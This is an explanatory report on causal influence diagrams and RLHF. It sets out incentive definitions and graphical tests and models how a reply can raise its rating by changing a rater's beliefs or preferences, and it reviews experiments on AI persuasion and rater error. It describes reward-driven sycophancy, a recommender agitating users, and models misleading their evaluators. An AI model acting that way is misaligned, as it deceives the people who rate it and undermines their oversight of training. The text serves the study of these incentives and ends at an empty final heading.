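# Causal influence diagrams of RLHF and the incentive to influence human raters

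## Human-feedback training, causal influence diagrams and the definitions of incentives

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly language models, on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good output but most people can tell which of two outputs is better. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers still use it as one stage in training new models.

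The reward in RLHF comes from people or from a model of people, so anything that changes a person's judgment of an output can change the reward. A clear and correct answer may earn a high rating, but so may one that flatters the rater or leaves them with a false belief. To find out which of these effects the training rewards, one has to trace the effects of an output and identify which ones affect the reward.

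A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of causes and effects that also marks an agent's decisions and rewards. Since 2019, researchers at DeepMind and several universities have defined an agent's incentives in such a graph and developed tests to determine from the arrows alone whether an incentive is possible.

### Training on human comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides human-feedback training into three steps. Developers begin with a language model that already follows instructions. They then collect human preference data and use it to train a reward model, a network that predicts which output a person would prefer. Finally, they train the language model (the "policy" in reinforcement learning) to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, whose training method was standard around the time of ChatGPT's release, OpenAI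 used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in the last step.

The preference data are comparisons. The language model writes two outputs for the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. To get from such choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of pairwise contests in which each item has a hidden strength and the stronger item wins more often. Write $c$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the outputs and $r$ for the score. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is then

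$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(c,y_1)}}{e^{r(c,y_1)} + e^{r(c,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(c,y_1) - r(c,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that a rater prefers the first output depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when the first output scores 1 higher, and about 95% when it scores 3 higher.

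The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an output together. Developers fit its parameters $\theta$ by minimising, over all recorded comparisons,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(c, y^{+}) - r_\theta(c, y^{-})\big),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the output that the person chose and $y^{-}$ the one that the person rejected. The loss is small when the chosen output scores well above the rejected one. Nothing in it refers to the reason for the choice. If raters pick an answer because it is accurate, the score of accurate answers goes up. If they pick it because it is long or agrees with them, length and agreement go up in the same way, and length bias is in fact a familiar defect of models trained like this.

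In the last step the policy $\pi$ writes outputs to fresh prompts and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it towards higher scores, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c)}\big[\, r_\theta(c,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the starting model, and a small one lets it move further to increase the score. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will produce bad outputs that score well.

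In its usual form this is a one-step problem, known in reinforcement learning as a bandit problem. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, the output does not affect which prompt comes next, and the whole output receives a single numerical reward. This makes single-turn RLHF, in which each reply gets credit only for its own reward, the simplest case to analyse. Developers can also treat a conversation of several turns as one longer problem.

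Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training that use both RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to, say, a mathematics problem. RLHF mostly covers what such a program cannot check, such as style and subtle preferences, so humans still judge the outputs whose correctness is hardest to establish by other means.

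### Causal influence diagrams

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis. Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966, and he and James Matheson later introduced the diagrams to help people make hard choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to represent a machine-learning system's situation and study what a system that optimises its objective in that situation will do.

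A CID is a directed graph without cycles, with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it earns, and chance nodes for facts about the world. The agent's task is to maximise the expected sum of its utility nodes. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link, and it also shows what the agent can observe when it decides. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way.

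The standard example in this literature is a content recommender, a system that picks posts for a user and earns clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests. They do not want the system to make the user more extreme so that the clicks come more easily. The diagram has five nodes:

- The user's original opinion affects the system's model of that opinion, and it also affects the opinion that the user holds later.
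- The model of the opinion has an information link to the decision, which is the choice of posts.
- The posts affect the user's later opinion, called the influenced opinion, and they affect clicks directly.
- The influenced opinion affects clicks, which are the utility.

The arrows in a causal influence diagram must represent causal effects, whereas older influence diagrams only had to give the right probabilities under each possible policy. Two diagrams can agree on all of those probabilities even though one lacks an arrow for an effect that exists in the world. Everitt and colleagues construct such a pair, and the diagram without the arrow fails to show an incentive that exists. An analyst who reads incentives from a graph therefore has to defend each arrow as a claim about what would happen if somebody changed the node at its tail.

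The graph shows which variables affect which, but not how much or in what direction. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) adds this information. It is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, \mathbf{F}, P\rangle$, where $\mathcal{G}$ is the diagram and $\mathcal{E}$ contains a noise variable for each node, representing whatever the diagram omits. For every node except the decision, $\mathbf{F}$ contains a function that computes the node's value from its parents and its noise variable. $P$ is a probability distribution over the noise variables, which are independent of one another. The decision has no function until the agent picks one, called the policy $\pi$. A policy is optimal if it maximises expected total utility $\mathcal{U}$.

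A toy model of the recommender has only three variables, which are posts, opinion and clicks. The posts $D$ are either apolitical (0) or political (1), and the user's opinion $O$ is either calm (0) or stirred up (1). Political posts always stir the user up and apolitical posts never do, so $O = D$. Clicks are given by $U = 2 + 3O - D$, which means that being stirred up adds three clicks, while political posts in themselves reduce clicks by one. Apolitical posts then earn 2 clicks and political posts earn 4, so the optimal policy shows political posts even though the user likes them less.

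A full model lets us work out what would happen under an intervention. The intervention $\mathrm{do}(O=0)$ disconnects the opinion from its causes and fixes it at calm, while all other functions stay the same. The symbol $U_{O=0}$ denotes the value that clicks would then take, which is $2 + 0 - 1 = 1$ with political posts. A soft intervention replaces a node's function with a different function instead of a constant.

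Information, unlike influence, can travel against the arrows. Wet ground, for example, is evidence of rain although it does not cause rain. Whether one node can be informative about another, given what the agent already observes, therefore depends on the paths between them, where a path may follow arrows in either direction. On a chain ($A \to W \to B$) or a fork ($A \leftarrow W \to B$), information flows unless the agent observes the middle node, which blocks the path. At a collider ($A \to W \leftarrow B$), information flows only if the agent observes the middle node or one of its effects. In the textbook example, either a burglary or a small earthquake can set off a burglar alarm. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent, but once the alarm has rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. If every path between two nodes is blocked, the nodes are d-separated, and observing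 one gives no new information about the other in any model with that graph.

### Four incentives

Everitt and colleagues define four properties that a node $X$ can have in relation to an agent with one decision $D$, two about information and two about influence. In each pair, the older property concerns what the agent would gain from an extra ability, and the newer one concerns the agent with only the abilities it already has.

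A node $X$ has value of information for a decision $D$ if the agent could achieve higher expected utility with an information link from $X$ to $D$ than without one. This only makes sense for nodes that the decision does not affect, since nobody can observe the consequences of a choice before making it. Under the graphical test, observing $X$ has no value in any model if $X$ is d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of $D$, given $D$ and the agent's other observations. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that observes a person's step count and recommends how many calories they should eat. An estimate of walking distance computed from the step count adds nothing once the system has the step count. The person's actual physical activity would be useful to observe, but the system has no sensor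 for it.

Information links that fail this test are uninformative ("nonrequisite" in the papers), and deleting them all gives the minimal reduction of the graph. Both the response incentive and the value of control depend on this minimal reduction.

A node $X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy would change its decision under some change to $X$. In symbols, for every optimal policy there is some intervention $\mathrm{do}(X=x)$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise such that $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$. The intervention comes after the agent has fixed its policy, so the decision changes only if that existing policy passes the change through. A graph admits a response incentive on $X$ exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to $D$.

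A response incentive differs from value of information, as a second example in *Agent Incentives* shows. A university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. By assumption, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and gender affects neither. Race has no value of information, because the school already provides any useful information that race could. It does have a response incentive, because a change of race would change the school and therefore the prediction. If the university withholds the school from the predictor, race has value of information but no response incentive, since a predictor can be optimal without responding to it.

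A node has value of control if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by setting the node, whether or not it is able to. Formally, a node $X$ has value of control if $V^*_g > V^*$ for at least one function $g$ with the same inputs as the node's own function. Here $V^*$ is the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in the original model, and $V^*_g$ is the highest that any policy can reach once $g$ replaces the node's own function. A graph admits value of control for $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to a utility node.

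The 2019 report used only value of information and value of control, which it called observation incentive and intervention incentive. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that these overstate what drives an agent's choices. A chess program would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, so resignation has value of control, but the program cannot cause it. A pilot whose altimeter is beyond repair would gain from knowing the altitude but cannot respond to it. In the recommender, every node except the decision has a path to clicks, so they all admit value of control, including the opinion the user held before the system showed anything.

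The instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short, adds the requirement that the agent can actually affect the node. Its definition uses a nested counterfactual, which is a hypothetical inside another hypothetical. First ask what value $X$ would take if the agent decided $d$, and call that value $X_d$. Then ask what the agent would earn if $X$ took that value while everything else followed from the decision that the policy really makes. The answer is $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$. A control incentive exists on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some situation $\mathbf{pa}^D$ that the agent may observe, with positive probability, and some alternative decision $d$ for which

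$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \;\big|\; \mathbf{pa}^D\,\big] \neq 0.$$

In an essay for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a more intuitive reading of control incentives. They imagine the agent's decision split into two copies, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that acts by every other route. The agent has a control incentive on $X$ if changing the first copy changes the agent's reward.

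In the toy recommender, the optimal policy shows political posts and earns 4 clicks. If the user saw the same posts but held the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced, clicks would fall to $2 + 0 - 1 = 1$. Three of the four clicks depend on the posts' effect on the user's opinion, so there is a control incentive on opinion.

The graphical test for a control incentive is the simplest of the four. A graph admits a control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node (or ends at $X$, if $X$ is itself a utility node). In the five-node recommender, only the influenced opinion and the clicks qualify. The table compares the four tests.

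| Incentive | Question | Test on the graph | Recommender nodes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent earn more if it could observe X first? | X is not d-separated from downstream utility, given the decision and the other observations | original opinion, model of opinion |
| Response incentive | Must an optimal decision change when X changes? | Directed path from X to the decision, without uninformative links | original opinion, model of opinion |
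| Value of control | Would the agent earn more if it could set X? | Directed path from X to utility, without uninformative links | all four nodes other than the decision |
| Control incentive | Does the decision's effect on utility through X matter? | Directed path from the decision through X to utility | influenced opinion, clicks |

The result on influenced opinion worried the designers. It may be easier to predict what an agitated user will click on, so a recommender could raise its click rate by first agitating the user. Carey and colleagues connect this to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a reinforcement learner changes the state of the world to get reward, and that for a recommender the relevant state is the user's brain. The diagram also suggests where to intervene. Designers can't stop posts from influencing opinions, but they can cut the arrow from opinion to reward,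 for instance by rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones.

Later work has reused the path test unchanged. *MONA* (2025), which proposes training an agent on one step at a time to prevent multi-step schemes, restates the theorem as a lemma and uses it to list the nodes its agent could benefit from controlling. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also uses CIDs to formulate its problem of how to get an AI system to report what it knows.

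### Why the tests are sound and complete

Each test is sound, meaning that if a node fails it, no model with that graph has the incentive. Each test is also complete, meaning that if a node passes, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. A more precise test would therefore need information beyond the graph.

The proofs of soundness and completeness for the control incentive are both short. For soundness, suppose no directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to utility. Then either the decision has no path to $X$, or $X$ has no path to utility. In the first case, $X$ takes the same value whatever the agent decides, so $X_d = X$. In the second, changing $X$ doesn't change utility. Either way, $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$, so the inequality in the definition cannot hold. For completeness, Everitt and colleagues take any graph that contains such a path and build a model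 in which the decision is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the one before it, and every node off the path is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy picks 1 and earns 1. If $X$ instead took the value it has when the decision is 0, utility would be 0.

The proof for the response incentive also uses the fact that some optimal policy always ignores the uninformative observations. Any optimal policy can be turned into one like this by fixing one possible value for those observations and having the agent always act as if it had seen that value. The agent loses nothing, because those observations give no information about utility. If the minimal reduction has no path from $X$ to the decision, this policy does not respond to $X$, so not every optimal policy does.

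The proof in the other direction uses a guessing game. A hidden coin shows +1 or −1, utility is the product of the coin and the decision, and the agent can learn what the coin shows only through a message that travels along the path from $X$. An agent that reads the message always gets a utility of 1. Setting $X$ to 0 erases the message, so the decision can match the coin only by chance and the expected utility is 0. Since expected utility would fall from 1 to 0, the decision must have depended on $X$. When the information reaches the agent through colliders, the game has several coins, and further observations reveal only whether two neighbouring coins agree. The agent multiplies the signs together to recover the one it needs.

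The same construction proves completeness for value of information. Other researchers had proved soundness by 2001, but completeness remained open. According to *Agent Incentives*, a 1999 attempt to prove it failed because it showed only that utility depends statistically on the observation. Such a dependence can exist even when knowing the observation would not help the agent make a better decision.

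### What a path in the graph proves

In these theorems, a graph "admits" an incentive when at least one model with that graph has it. The model used in the proof may be very different from the system under study, so a system may lack an incentive that its graph admits. If we change the click function in the toy recommender to $U = 2 + D$, clicks depend on the posts and not on the user's opinion. The graph can keep its arrow from opinion to clicks, because a function may ignore one of its inputs, so it still admits a control incentive on opinion. But the optimal policy now earns 3 clicks whatever happens to the opinion, so this model has no such incentive.

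Finding no path is a stronger result than finding one, because it rules out the incentive in every model with that graph. The only way to dispute that conclusion is to dispute the graph. A path shows only that the incentive is possible. Showing that the actual functions produce it requires an experiment or an argument about how people and training behave. Published work does not always distinguish between a diagram that admits an incentive and an agent that has one. *MONA* states its theorem in terms of incentives that an agent "has", but the lemma behind it establishes only what the diagram admits.

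A system can also have a control incentive on $X$ without aiming to influence $X$, because the definition requires only that the effect through $X$ change the utility, whether up or down. Suppose that clicks are $U = 2 + 5D - O$. Political posts earn 6 and apolitical posts 2, so the optimal policy again shows political posts. If the user's opinion had stayed calm, the same posts would have earned 7. The recommender therefore has a control incentive on opinion, even though it shows political posts despite their effect on the user. In 2015, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed a narrower notion of intention, which picks out only the nodes that determine what the optimal policy does. Everitt and colleagues grant that it is more refined, but object that its definition is not properly formal and may not apply to every diagram.

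The authors also list other limits. The tests return yes or no, so they cannot rank incentives or tell a strong one from a negligible one. They also require the causal structure to be known. Part of that structure is easy to know because designers decide what a system observes and what rewards it receives. Arrows that run through people are harder, because the design does not specify how reading an answer changes what a person believes. Relationships that change over time are also hard to draw. Carey and colleagues warn about proxies as well. If two nodes move together, removing the incentive on one may change nothing in practice, because an incentive on the other can lead to the same decisions.

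All four definitions describe optimal policies, or the most utility that any policy could achieve. They predict behaviour only to the extent that training gets near the optimum, which is why Carey and colleagues speak of assuming an agent that is "smart enough". In RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the starting model depends on the policy's probabilities and not just on its output, whereas a utility node is a function of its parents' values. A diagram with the reward as its only utility node therefore describes what a policy would gain if the penalty's weight, $\beta$, were zero. With a larger $\beta$, the reward still favours the same behaviour, but the trained model may stop well short of it.

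The theorems cover one agent making one decision. This includes supervised learning, bandit problems and the choice of a whole policy treated as a single decision. Single-turn RLHF is a bandit problem, so the tests apply to it directly, with the output as the decision and the reward as the utility.

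## How the rater is drawn: beliefs, preferences and judgment

To run these tests on RLHF, an analyst first has to represent the rater in the diagram. In the simplest case, a person reads the output and their rating is used directly as the reward, without a reward model. What the person believes and what they want from an answer can both change between reading and rating. The diagram therefore has separate nodes for their beliefs before and after reading, and likewise for their preferences, just as the recommender diagram of Everitt and colleagues separates the user's original opinion from the influenced one.

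### The single-turn diagram

| Node | Arrows come from | What the arrows claim |
|---|---|---|
| $C$, the prompt | $B_0$ and $P_0$ if the rater wrote it, otherwise nothing | People's questions depend on what they believe and want |
| $Y$, the output (decision) | $C$ | The model reads the prompt before it writes |
| $V$, the true quality | $C$, $Y$ | Quality depends on the answer and on the request |
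| $B_1$, beliefs after reading | $B_0$, $Y$, $V$ | Readers revise their beliefs in light of the text and of any check they make on it |
| $P_1$, preferences after reading | $P_0$, $Y$ | Reading can shift what a person values in an answer |
| $J$, the judgment | $B_1$, $P_1$, $C$ | Raters mark an answer by what they think of it, what they value and what the prompt asked for |
| $R$, the reward (utility) | $J$ | The training system turns the rating into a number |

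Developers build the links from the prompt to the output and from the rating to the reward. The arrows into $B_1$, $P_1$ and $J$, and those from a user's beliefs and preferences to the prompt, are claims about people. The model observes only the prompt, so it can't see $B_0$ or $P_0$, though it may be able to infer something about them.

$B_1$ covers everything the rater believes after reading, about the subject and about the output itself, including its length and whether its code runs. The diagram therefore has no direct arrow from $Y$ to $J$. An analyst who thinks some features sway raters without their noticing would add one. If the rater compares two outputs, the second output gets its own arrows into $B_1$ and $P_1$.

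True quality is the hardest node to place. It affects the reward only if the rater has some evidence of it beyond the text, such as a test run or a source they looked up. The arrow from $V$ to $B_1$ represents this evidence. Without that arrow, ratings can still correlate with quality, because the output affects both. Suppose a software update breaks a piece of code after the model writes it but before anyone rates it. A rater who runs the code will mark it down, but one who only reads it will give it the same mark as if it still worked, because the text has not changed. This applies even to an expert, whose ratings may be very accurate on average.

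For some requests the diagram needs another arrow, from $P_0$ to $V$, because the quality of the response depends partly on the taste of the person who asked for it. This is true of a birthday poem, but not of whether code runs.

Written as functions, the part of the model inside the rater is

$$B_1 = f_B(B_0, Y, V, \varepsilon_B), \qquad P_1 = f_P(P_0, Y, \varepsilon_P), \qquad J = f_J(B_1, P_1, C, \varepsilon_J),$$

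where each $\varepsilon$ is the noise variable of its node.

### Three ways to overrate the same code

Beliefs, preferences and judgment can each go wrong on their own and still produce the same rating. Suppose a prompt asks for a program that counts the days between two dates. The model returns code that fails in leap years, together with a confident explanation. Let $b$ be the probability that a rater gives to the code working, $s$ the confidence of the prose (here 1), and $w$ the weight that the rater puts on working code as against confident prose. The rating is

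$$J = w\,b + (1-w)\,s + \text{slip}.$$

A careful rater who knows about the bug ($b=0$) and cares mostly about working code ($w=0.8$) gives the output 0.2.

Ana has the same preferences, but the explanation convinces her that the code works. With $b=0.9$, she gives a rating of 0.92. Ben knows that the code fails, but reading the explanation has made him value confident prose for its own sake. His weight on working code drops to 0.1, so he gives 0.9. Carla knows about the bug and wants to give 0.2, but she is in a hurry and clicks 0.9.

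If all three raters see a failed test, Ana's rating falls to 0.2 and Ben's doesn't change. Carla learns nothing new from the test, but she will correct her rating if asked to look again. So better evidence fixes errors of belief, and a second look fixes slips. Neither fixes a changed preference, and people may disagree about whether Ben's rating needs fixing. But if Ben likes confident prose only because he thinks confident writers are usually right, then the change was in his beliefs, and the failed test should lower his rating.

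### What a coarser graph cannot ask

Causal work on preference data often leaves out the rater's beliefs and preferences. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the prompt is the context, the pair of responses is the treatment and the recorded preference is the outcome. In this report's notation, the output $Y$ affects $J$ directly, $J$ affects $R$, and the prompt affects both $Y$ and $J$. Substituting the functions for $B_1$ and $P_1$ into the function for $J$ gives this coarser graph, with $B_0$ and $P_0$ counted as part of the noise.

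The coarse graph is enough for many purposes, such as estimating, with suitable data, how much an extra paragraph raises an answer's chance of winning. But it doesn't distinguish between Ana, Ben and Carla, who each read the code and gave it about 0.9. Nor does it show whether a rating would change if the rater discovered a bug, or whether the output left the rater with a false belief. The graphical tests for incentives give results only for nodes in the graph, so they can't give results about beliefs if the graph has no node for them. The coarse graph also doesn't help developers decide whether to give raters test results, train them differently or ask each question twice.

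The finer graph is harder to check. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the available datasets contain prompts, responses and labels, often timestamps and sometimes rater identities, but usually no direct measure of the rater's condition. Ordinary training data therefore can't distinguish a changed belief from a changed preference. Distinguishing them requires an experiment that manipulates or measures one of them separately from the rating.

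### Paid raters and users

Some raters are paid workers who judge answers to other people's prompts, and others are users who rate replies to their own. If developers assign prompts to paid workers at random, a worker's beliefs and preferences don't affect the prompt. Users choose what to ask and how to ask it, so both $B_0$ and $P_0$ affect $C$. For example, someone who is sure that a supplement cures colds may ask why it does, and the wording of that question is evidence of the belief. The same applies to workers who are paid to chat with a model and rate its replies, because they write their own prompts.

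Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, draw both cases and show that they have different statistical consequences. In their example, medical experts tend to ask about niche topics, so they get answers full of jargon, which they also tend to prefer. The rater's expertise is then a confounder, a common cause of the answer the rater sees and the preference the rater expresses. A reward model trained on the pooled data may overestimate how much other people like jargon, because the raters who saw jargon-heavy answers were mostly experts who like them.

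Random assignment of prompts removes this confounding. But experts and laypeople still disagree, and a reward model fitted to the average of their ratings may suit neither group. If random assignment isn't possible, analysts can compare ratings within each type of user. They need a record of the users' relevant traits, and every type of user must have some chance of seeing every kind of prompt and answer.

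The coarse graph causes more problems with users than with paid raters. A structural causal influence model needs independent noise variables. If an analyst treats a user's starting beliefs as noise, that noise affects both the prompt and the judgment, which violates this condition. The analyst therefore has to draw $B_0$ and $P_0$ explicitly. With paid raters and random prompts, leaving them out loses detail but violates no assumption.

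Users may also have better evidence of quality than paid workers. They know what they meant by the question, and they may run any code in the response before they rate it. A paid worker with a few minutes for each comparison often has only the text to judge by.

### Evidence that text changes beliefs

Recent experiments leave little doubt that text from a language model can change what people think. Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems persuaded people more than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters did, even when the human experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited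 to human writing speed and message length.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found effects that depend on the topic. In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after either chatting with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or reading static cards that favoured one side. The model always had a hidden goal. In one condition it was also told to use manipulative tactics, and in another it was told not to deceive.

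On public policy, both versions of the model strengthened people's views more often than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. Yet 30.3% of the responses from the version with manipulative instructions contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the version without them. In finance, both versions also strengthened views more often than the cards did. In health, the version without manipulative instructions did so less often than the cards.

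Akbulut and colleagues call all of these results belief change, but their definition includes preferences. Participants in the finance studies divided a sum between two funds to make the most profit, so a new division mainly reflects a new belief about returns. Participants in the health studies chose between a more effective supplement and one with less risk of side effects. Someone who switches may have changed their mind about the size of the risk ($B_1$) or about how much risk they will accept ($P_1$), and the scale does not distinguish between the two.

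Both teams studied conversations in which the AI's task was to persuade. An ordinary reply is a single message that usually has another purpose. The researchers also measured opinions on an issue, whereas RLHF uses a rating of the reply. Their results establish that text can change beliefs, but are little evidence of how much a typical answer changes the beliefs of the person rating it. Studies of RLHF-trained models that mislead their own evaluators are closer to that case.

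### Evidence that beliefs and interfaces change judgments

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested the step from belief to judgment more directly. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, they asked people to help improve a self-driving car by comparing pairs of simulated drives. In each of 15 pairs, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster in a way that left less room for error. Beforehand, some participants watched a video of the car driving well, others watched one of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a control group watched neither.

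People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than people who had seen the good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small (a Cliff's delta of 0.31, where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap), and neither group differed significantly from the control group. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group. They used only answers in which participants reported extremely high confidence, which may have affected the comparison because the videos could have changed how confident people felt.

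Participants watched the videos before the drives they judged, so the experiment supports the arrows from earlier beliefs to judgment. It does not test whether an output changes its own rating by changing beliefs. In written comments, participants who saw the crash described the car's abilities less favourably, which suggests that the videos affected beliefs about the car in particular.

Dandekar and colleagues also ran a simulation in which raters had the same preferences and differed only in their beliefs about the agent. Each simulated rater judged a move by what it expected the agent to do next, so a path along a cliff looked good to a rater who thought the agent never slipped. When the agent made no random moves, training on labels from a rater who knew this gave an average score of 7.92, while training on labels from a rater who thought half of the moves were random gave 3.47.

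Interfaces can change judgments too. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a delivery game in which each move loses a point, a coin earns one and the destination earns 50. Participants then compared short stretches of play. Even with fixed values, people can reasonably judge a stretch either by the points it earned or by how far its moves fell short of the best available. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win, for example, looks good by the first standard but bad by the second.

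The researchers tried to move people towards one standard or the other:

- Displaying the relevant number next to each path shifted choices towards either standard ($p < 0.01$, with 39 to 43 people per group).
- Training people to apply a standard also worked for both ($p < 0.01$, ten people per group). When participants then judged a different game, only the training in adding up points still had a significant effect.
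- Changing the question had a weaker effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people towards adding up points ($p < 0.05$, nine per group), but a question about better decision-making had no significant effect.

The groups that received training or a new question were small, so their null results are weak evidence. But the experiment still separates judgment from preference, because everyone learned the same scoring rules and none of the interventions changed them. In the diagram, a new question or display is a soft intervention on $J$ that does not change $P_1$. Developers choose a question and a display whenever they design a rating page.

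### Careless and tired raters

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when their choices are swapped. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained some of their choices. In four of the 20 trials, the explanation page showed the rejected response as if the person had picked it. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps. One participant chose a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, for its accuracy.

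Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences while answering. The experiment supports this but does not show that 91% of labels, or even any, are wrong. Participants chose before the swap, and in normal training that choice is the label. Some wrote explanations that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered it without noticing the swap. A more direct sign of noise in $J$ is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin flips.

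Independent slips mostly average out over many raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned with errors that do not. They suggest that long exposure to distressing or stressful work could change what raters reward, and that people who work under the same conditions could shift in the same direction. If $s$ is the rater's state, the preference that a reward model learns is an average over states,

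$$\bar p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sigma\big(r(c,y_1 \mid s) - r(c,y_2 \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

As an invented example, suppose that rested raters score an accurate answer 1 higher than a comforting one, and exhausted raters do the reverse. Rested raters then choose the accurate answer 73% of the time and exhausted raters 27%. If two thirds of the raters are exhausted, the accurate answer wins only 42% of comparisons, and collecting more labels from the same workforce will not change that. Nobody has yet shown that this effect exists in RLHF data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit and a pilot study to look for it, but do not measure it.

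### From one reply to lasting preferences

The arrow from $Y$ to $P_1$ has the least evidence behind it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately held values fixed, Dandekar and colleagues manipulated beliefs, and Akbulut and colleagues took measurements straight after the conversation. None tested whether reading one reply changes what a person values in later ones.

The best evidence that preferences can shift this easily comes from earlier experiments that Wu cites. In one, researchers secretly swapped people's choices between photographs of faces, and the false choices influenced later ones. In another, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, which changed how those people intended to vote. In both cases, though, people changed after they came to believe they had made a choice they hadn't. That suggests a different arrow, from a person's judgment to their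 later preferences, which would matter for a rater who makes hundreds of judgments.

In single-turn training, raters usually score a reply right after reading it, so a taste for confident prose can raise the reward even if it fades within the hour. Lasting changes matter when the same person rates again, and models of conversation in which the reward function changes over time cover that case. To test directly for lasting changes, researchers could have people read one randomly chosen reply and, a week later, choose between accurate and confident answers on unrelated subjects.

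Until somebody runs such a test, it is safer to draw the arrow. Diagrams can only rule incentives out, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes, so a missing arrow can produce a false guarantee about people's preferences. That is a worse error than missing a true guarantee because of an unnecessary arrow.

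## What a single reply is rewarded for controlling

Suppose a person reads each reply and their rating is the reward. By the path test, the nodes that admit a control incentive are those on a directed path from the output $Y$ to the reward $R$. There are three such paths: one through the rater's beliefs ($Y \to B_1 \to J \to R$), one through their preferences ($Y \to P_1 \to J \to R$), and one through the reply's true quality and the rater's evidence of it ($Y \to V \to B_1 \to J \to R$).

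The table gives the result for every node except the decision.

| Node | Admits a control incentive? | Admits value of control? |
|---|---|---|
| $B_1$, beliefs after reading | yes | yes |
| $P_1$, preferences after reading | only if replies can change preferences | yes |
| $J$, judgment | yes | yes |
| $R$, reward | yes | yes |
| $V$, true quality | only if quality affects the rater's evidence | only if quality affects the rater's evidence |
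| $B_0$, $P_0$, beliefs and preferences before reading | no | yes |
| $C$, prompt | no | yes |

If raters only read the text, $V$ has no path to the reward, and where quality and persuasiveness come apart, the reward follows persuasiveness.

The rater's starting beliefs, $B_0$, affect the reward. Someone who already trusts the model will rate its replies more highly, so the model would get more reward if it could choose such a rater. $B_0$ therefore has value of control, as do the rater's starting preferences, $P_0$. But the rater held these beliefs and preferences before the reply existed, so no reply can change them. The model can only estimate them and write to suit them, which is how sycophancy can arise. The model can't choose its prompt either, although an easier question might bring more reward.

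A node without a control incentive can still change. Everitt and colleagues point out that their definition leaves out side effects, so every optimal policy may alter something that has no path to utility. Suppose a reply about a medicine states the right dose but leaves the rater with a false idea of who discovered it. If the rating depends only on the dose, training neither rewards nor discourages the false idea. To show this in the diagram, an analyst has to split $B_1$ into the beliefs that affect the rating and those that do not.

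### An accurate reply and a confident one

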